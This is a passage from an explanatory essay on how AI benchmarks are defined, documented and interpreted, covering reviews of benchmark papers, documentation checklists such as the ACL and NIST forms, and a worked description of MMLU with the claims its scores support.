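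The total depends heavily on the choice and weighting of abilities. GPT-5 has 90% of the points for the first four abilities in the table and 35% of those for the other six. Adding up points also lets high scores on some abilities offset low scores on others. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would be 0%, because it scored nothing for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could be misleading. They recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

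The ten abilities may not be the right ones for a machine. The theory rests on more than a century of research into how people's test scores vary together, which is good evidence about people but doesn't show that models' abilities divide in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also drew on research into human abilities, but they don't consider working memory and processing speed very informative about AI systems. Those two abilities make up a fifth of the AGI score.

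The score for storing memories also depends on what counts as part of the system. A company can save notes from earlier conversations and give them to the model when it needs them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds hide a weakness, since they are inefficient and break down as material accumulates over weeks. That is a fair point about the model, but a customer who wants an assistant to remember a shopping list may only care whether the product as a whole can do it.

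*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with a strong tradition of test construction and a precise standard of comparison, but criticizes the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. A well-educated adult at work also notices problems that nobody has asked about, and a system could score well on all ten abilities without doing so.

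## Writing the full description and the claims it permits

Once developers have labelled their items and checked the labels, they can fill in every row of a test description. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks best shows how much of this information authors publish. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, mostly by discarding papers that didn't seem to introduce a new benchmark. Twenty-nine experts rejected another 77 by hand.

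For each remaining paper, one expert answered a standard set of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims. Two experts independently answered the questions for a random sample of 46 papers, to show how much the answers depend on the reader. The last column of the table corrects for chance agreement by assuming that people who guess choose every answer equally often. If two experts agree on a yes/no question for a share P of the papers, the corrected value is 2P − 1.

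| Question | Result | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the authors define what they measure? | 78.2% do | 54% | 0.07 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions are | 49% | 0.32 |
| Do the authors offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% do | 54% | 0.31 |
| How did they choose the items? | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain | 38% | 0.12 |
| Do their claims fit the scope of their definition? | 96% do | 93% | 0.85 |

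The experts agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its subject. Two people who each said yes to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), so 78.2% is a very rough estimate of the share of papers that do. The experts probably disagreed partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a definition. For example, "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, describes the benchmark's items as grade-school mathematics problems that are useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Readers might disagree about whether this defines the ability or only describes the items.

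Authors' claims fitted their own definitions in 435 of 453 cases. This is the most reliable answer in the table and the most favourable to authors, and it is evidence against the view that researchers routinely overclaim in their papers. However, a broad definition permits broad claims. In 196 of 449 cases, authors claimed that their benchmark covered everything in the definition, while fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures suggest that the step from the items to the definition is more often the weak point than the step from the definition to the conclusions.

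Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist whose first three items cover definition and scope. Authors should give a definition precise enough to apply, state which parts of the ability the benchmark covers and which it excludes, and measure any distinct components separately. When a term is disputed, the team suggests stating what it does not include, for instance that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning. Under a later item, authors explain how the tasks and metrics follow from the definition. The team recommends publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

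### Templates and their enforcement

Authors already have several other forms to choose from. The best known is the datasheet, a list of questions that the makers of a dataset answer when they release it, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It resembles a data statement but applies to any kind of data. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar form specifically for language model benchmarks. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks as outside reviewers, using 46 criteria.

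The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Its peer-review service, ACL Rolling Review, publishes the questions and guidance on answering them. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft.

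| Instrument | Parts of the target domain it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Purpose, contents, collection, suitable and unsuitable uses | Nobody, unless a conference or publisher adopts them |
| ACL checklist | Language, genre, linguistic phenomena, people represented, intended use, limitations | Reviewers and conference organizers |
| BetterBench | Ability tested, its link to the task, use cases, how to interpret the score | Nobody, but the ratings are public |
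| BenchmarkCards | Goal, task, field of use, language, source, format, scoring, limitations, unsuitable uses | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Purpose of the evaluation, choice of benchmark, limits on claims | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

BenchmarkCards comes closest to a full description, but it has no field for the knowledge and skills that the items require. The ACL checklist has a question that mentions linguistic phenomena as one example of what documentation might cover, but the guidance below it covers only the language, the kind of text and the people who wrote it. An author who reports only those three things can honestly answer yes to the question.

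The ACL checklist is the only one of the five with penalties attached, and they are mild. Authors who answer no must give a reason, but ACL Rolling Review says a negative answer is not grounds for rejection. The organizers can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out the section references or reasons. They can do the same for misleading answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), which also announced that conferences would publish completed checklists from then on.

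NIST's draft, whose comment period closed on 31 March 2026, is aimed at technical staff who test models, including those at companies that only use them. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalize beyond what a benchmark covers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation notes on a web page about measurement that developers often claim "mathematical reasoning" when they have measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

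In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, published its own guide for outside evaluators. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), still linked to the January draft, and it repeats the definition and scope items from the review of 445 benchmarks almost word for word. It leaves out the interpretation of results, where a reader would most need the scope. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a stronger requirement by calling for evidence that evaluation results hold outside the test.

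NIST has since drafted a broader method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments due by 6 October. Under it, an organization starts from its own objectives and assembles tests to match. This suits a hospital or a housing charity better than choosing a benchmark by its name, but it is voluntary.

### How authors fill in the forms

Because ACL checklists are published, researchers can study how carefully authors answer them. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, containing 73,922 answers. In the main conference track, authors gave 2,074 negative answers that required a reason. For about 45% of these, the reason was left blank or was no longer than ten words.

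Length is a crude measure of a reason's quality, since a long reason may explain nothing and "We could not find the dataset's licence" is a good one in seven words. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question and yes to one that depends on it. For instance, some said that they used no data or other research materials and then that they had documented them. The paper's abstract says that only 6% of checklists contain contradictions, and doesn't explain the difference. Some of these authors may have documented their data properly but misread the general question.

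A positive answer doesn't guarantee that the paper contains the information either, because authors only have to name the section where it is supposed to be. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. They also describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more positive answers had higher acceptance rates and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Authors therefore have a reason to answer yes, and reviewers seldom have time to check several sections for each answer.

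Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in general in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a system that collects published information about benchmarks and test results, and checked how many of 28 fields it could fill for each of 635 benchmarks. The median was 3 fields, or 10.7%. But many of the fields come from automatically generated benchmark cards, and the system had a matching card for only 211 of the benchmarks, so the median benchmark has no card. Its developers may have described it fully in a paper that the system never used. The figure is therefore good evidence that readers can't find descriptions in one place, but weak evidence that developers don't write them.

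A completed form can also fail to limit the claims people make. In Sokol and colleagues' sample card for BBQ, the test of social bias, the entry for out-of-scope uses is "Deploying models without addressing biases", which few people would defend. A more useful entry would be treating BBQ accuracy alone as a measure of bias, since models that reason better also score higher on it.

### A full description of MMLU

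MMLU is a good benchmark to describe in full because it is widely used and its name suggests a broader ability than its items test. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020 as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In BetterBench, it received the lowest score of the 24 benchmarks, 5.5 out of 15. That score appears to cover MMLU's code, documentation and maintenance but not its design, so it helps little in deciding what MMLU measures.

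The description below uses the same rows as the one for the imaginary test of meal sentences and adds known faults and exclusions.

| Field | MMLU |
|---|---|
| General goal | To compare how much academic and professional knowledge language models acquired in training and can apply to exam questions |
| Task | Choose the correct answer to an exam question without looking anything up |
| Format and scoring | A question and four options as input, usually after five solved examples; one letter as output; accuracy, with 25% expected from guessing |
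| Data source | 14,042 English test questions that students collected from free online sources by 2020, including practice questions for US graduate and medical exams |
| Potential application | Comparing models in research; not validated for any practical decision |
| Knowledge and skills | Facts and methods from 57 subjects, including US law and customs; reading short questions and some longer cases; calculation; ruling out wrong options |
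| Known faults | Errors in an estimated 6.49% of questions; public since 2020, so models may have trained on them |
| Exclusions | Conversation, writing, long documents, other languages, later events, finding information, and questions without answer options |

The goal is the entry most likely to cause disagreement, because MMLU's name suggests a test of language understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the questions to online workers without special training, who scored 34.5%. These workers probably understood most of the questions but didn't know the answers. If MMLU mainly measured how well someone understands English, their score would imply that they understood very little of it.

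A high score is still some evidence that a model can read English of this kind. To separate reading from knowledge, developers could supply the relevant facts with each question.

The scoring entry also needs to state how accuracy is averaged. In MMLU, professional law has 1,534 test questions, while the smallest subjects have 100. If researchers average over all questions, professional law makes up 10.9% of the score, but if they average over subjects, it makes up 1.8%. Two teams can therefore publish different MMLU scores for identical answers.

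### Errors and cultural content

The estimate of faulty questions comes from Gema and colleagues (2024), who checked 100 questions from each subject by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* Some questions had a wrong answer stored as correct, and others were unclear, had several correct answers, or had none. Faults were much more common in some subjects, and affected 57% of the virology questions they checked.

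If the estimate is right, about 900 of the test questions are faulty. Scores of 92% and 93% differ by only about 140 questions, so a small lead among the best models may depend on which model happens to match the faulty answers. A lead of 20 points would require thousands of such coincidences. Researchers can therefore still use MMLU to separate weak models from strong ones, but a virology score on its own means very little.

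For *Global MMLU* (2025), which extends the benchmark to 42 languages, Singh and colleagues had people label the cultural content of 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. They found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge, such as knowledge of a region's customs, geography or laws. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight, so the share of culturally sensitive questions in the whole test could be higher or lower.

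One subject, moral scenarios, states its cultural assumptions explicitly. Its 895 questions, about 6% of the test, ask what is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". This wording states the condition well, since a reader in another country can see at once that the stored answers may not apply there. But the condition is no longer visible when researchers report one percentage for these and the 13,147 other questions.

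When Singh and colleagues labelled questions by cultural content, they found that models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the full set. MMLU translated into Swahili still tests whether a model can answer questions about US law, which is of limited use to a Kenyan school choosing a model to tutor its pupils.

### What an MMLU score supports

Suppose model A scores 90% on MMLU and model B scores 80%, with the same prompts and scoring. The description and the audits support at least these three statements.

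1. **Model A answered more MMLU questions correctly than model B.** With 14,042 questions, chance differences between samples amount to less than a point, and no plausible pattern of faulty answers would produce a lead of ten. This statement is only about the test itself, so it holds even if one model saw the questions in training.
2. **Model A would probably also do better on new English multiple-choice questions from the same subjects.** The new questions would have the same task, format and kind of source, and strong models tend to do well across tests of knowledge. The statement does require evidence that A's lead doesn't come from having memorized the test. A fresh set of questions, collected in the same way, would provide it.
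3. **Model A can use a large amount of academic knowledge to answer exam questions.** After allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 90% would mean that it knew about 87% of the answers. The true share could be lower, because a model can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. This statement also assumes that the model has not simply memorized the test.

The same scores do not support the following statements, although some of them could still be true.

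1. **Model A understands 90% of English, or understands it better than people do.** The questions were never a sample of what people use English for, and fluent speakers without the relevant education do badly on them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but they based this on the results of top exam candidates where they had them and on educated guesses where they did not. No group of experts took the whole test.
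2. **Model A is good enough to advise patients or tenants.** MMLU includes professional medicine and law, but each question supplies the relevant facts, which patients and tenants may not do. Scores on MedQA, a similar medical exam, hardly predicted which models did best on real hospital cases.
3. **Model A would do as well on the exams that pupils take in Kenya.** Those exams would have different questions about history, law and geography, and some would be in Swahili. Good results on a translation of MMLU would address the change of language but not the change of content.

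The description shows what additional evidence a wider claim would need, but it does not settle how wide a claim may be. Someone who wants to make the claim about Kenya can collect past exam papers there, and someone who wants to make the claim about patients can test the model with patients.

### Whether the description is worth its cost

A full description adds little to a paper's length. The table for MMLU takes up less than a page, and completed ACL checklists do not count towards a conference's page limit. Collecting the evidence behind the entries takes much more work. People checked 5,700 questions to estimate MMLU's error rate, and labelled half as many to measure its cultural content. Reuel and colleagues warn that strict requirements, such as involving subject experts, could discourage researchers with little money and reduce the variety of people who build benchmarks. A developer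 who cannot afford experts can still warn readers by writing "not checked" in the relevant field.

Software can also help write the description. Sokol and colleagues generated their first cards automatically from published papers and then had the benchmarks' developers correct them. This saves typing, but a program that summarizes a paper can't supply a decision the developers never made, such as which uses to exclude. If it produces a plausible entry anyway, the card will look as though they had made that decision.

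Careless answers are harder to prevent. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling questions that don't apply, which would remove the contradictions, and setting a minimum number of words for each reason. A word minimum would probably make the answers longer rather than better. Choosing fields that a reviewer can check against a handful of items seems more promising. A reviewer who reads twenty MMLU questions can see whether they are in English, have four options and require knowledge of US law, but not whether they measure "understanding".

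A careful description also does little to help people who never see it, such as those who read only the headline about Microsoft's SuperGLUE score. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results now inform insurance and regulatory decisions, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training.

Reuel and colleagues designed their evaluation cards partly for such readers. Policy staff said in interviews that they have little time for technical details, so the cards' standard view plainly states what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Interviewees mostly liked the cards, but nobody has yet tested whether readers who see the caveat draw narrower conclusions.

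Developers can make the scope harder to omit by including it in the wording that people repeat. "Model A answered 90% of a set of English multiple-choice exam questions correctly" is short enough for a press release, and a journalist who shortens it further will probably keep the word "exam". Developers of new benchmarks can also choose a name that describes the items. MMLU's name is too well established to change, but if it had been called "57 Exams in English", headline writers would have been much less likely to describe it as a test of language understanding.
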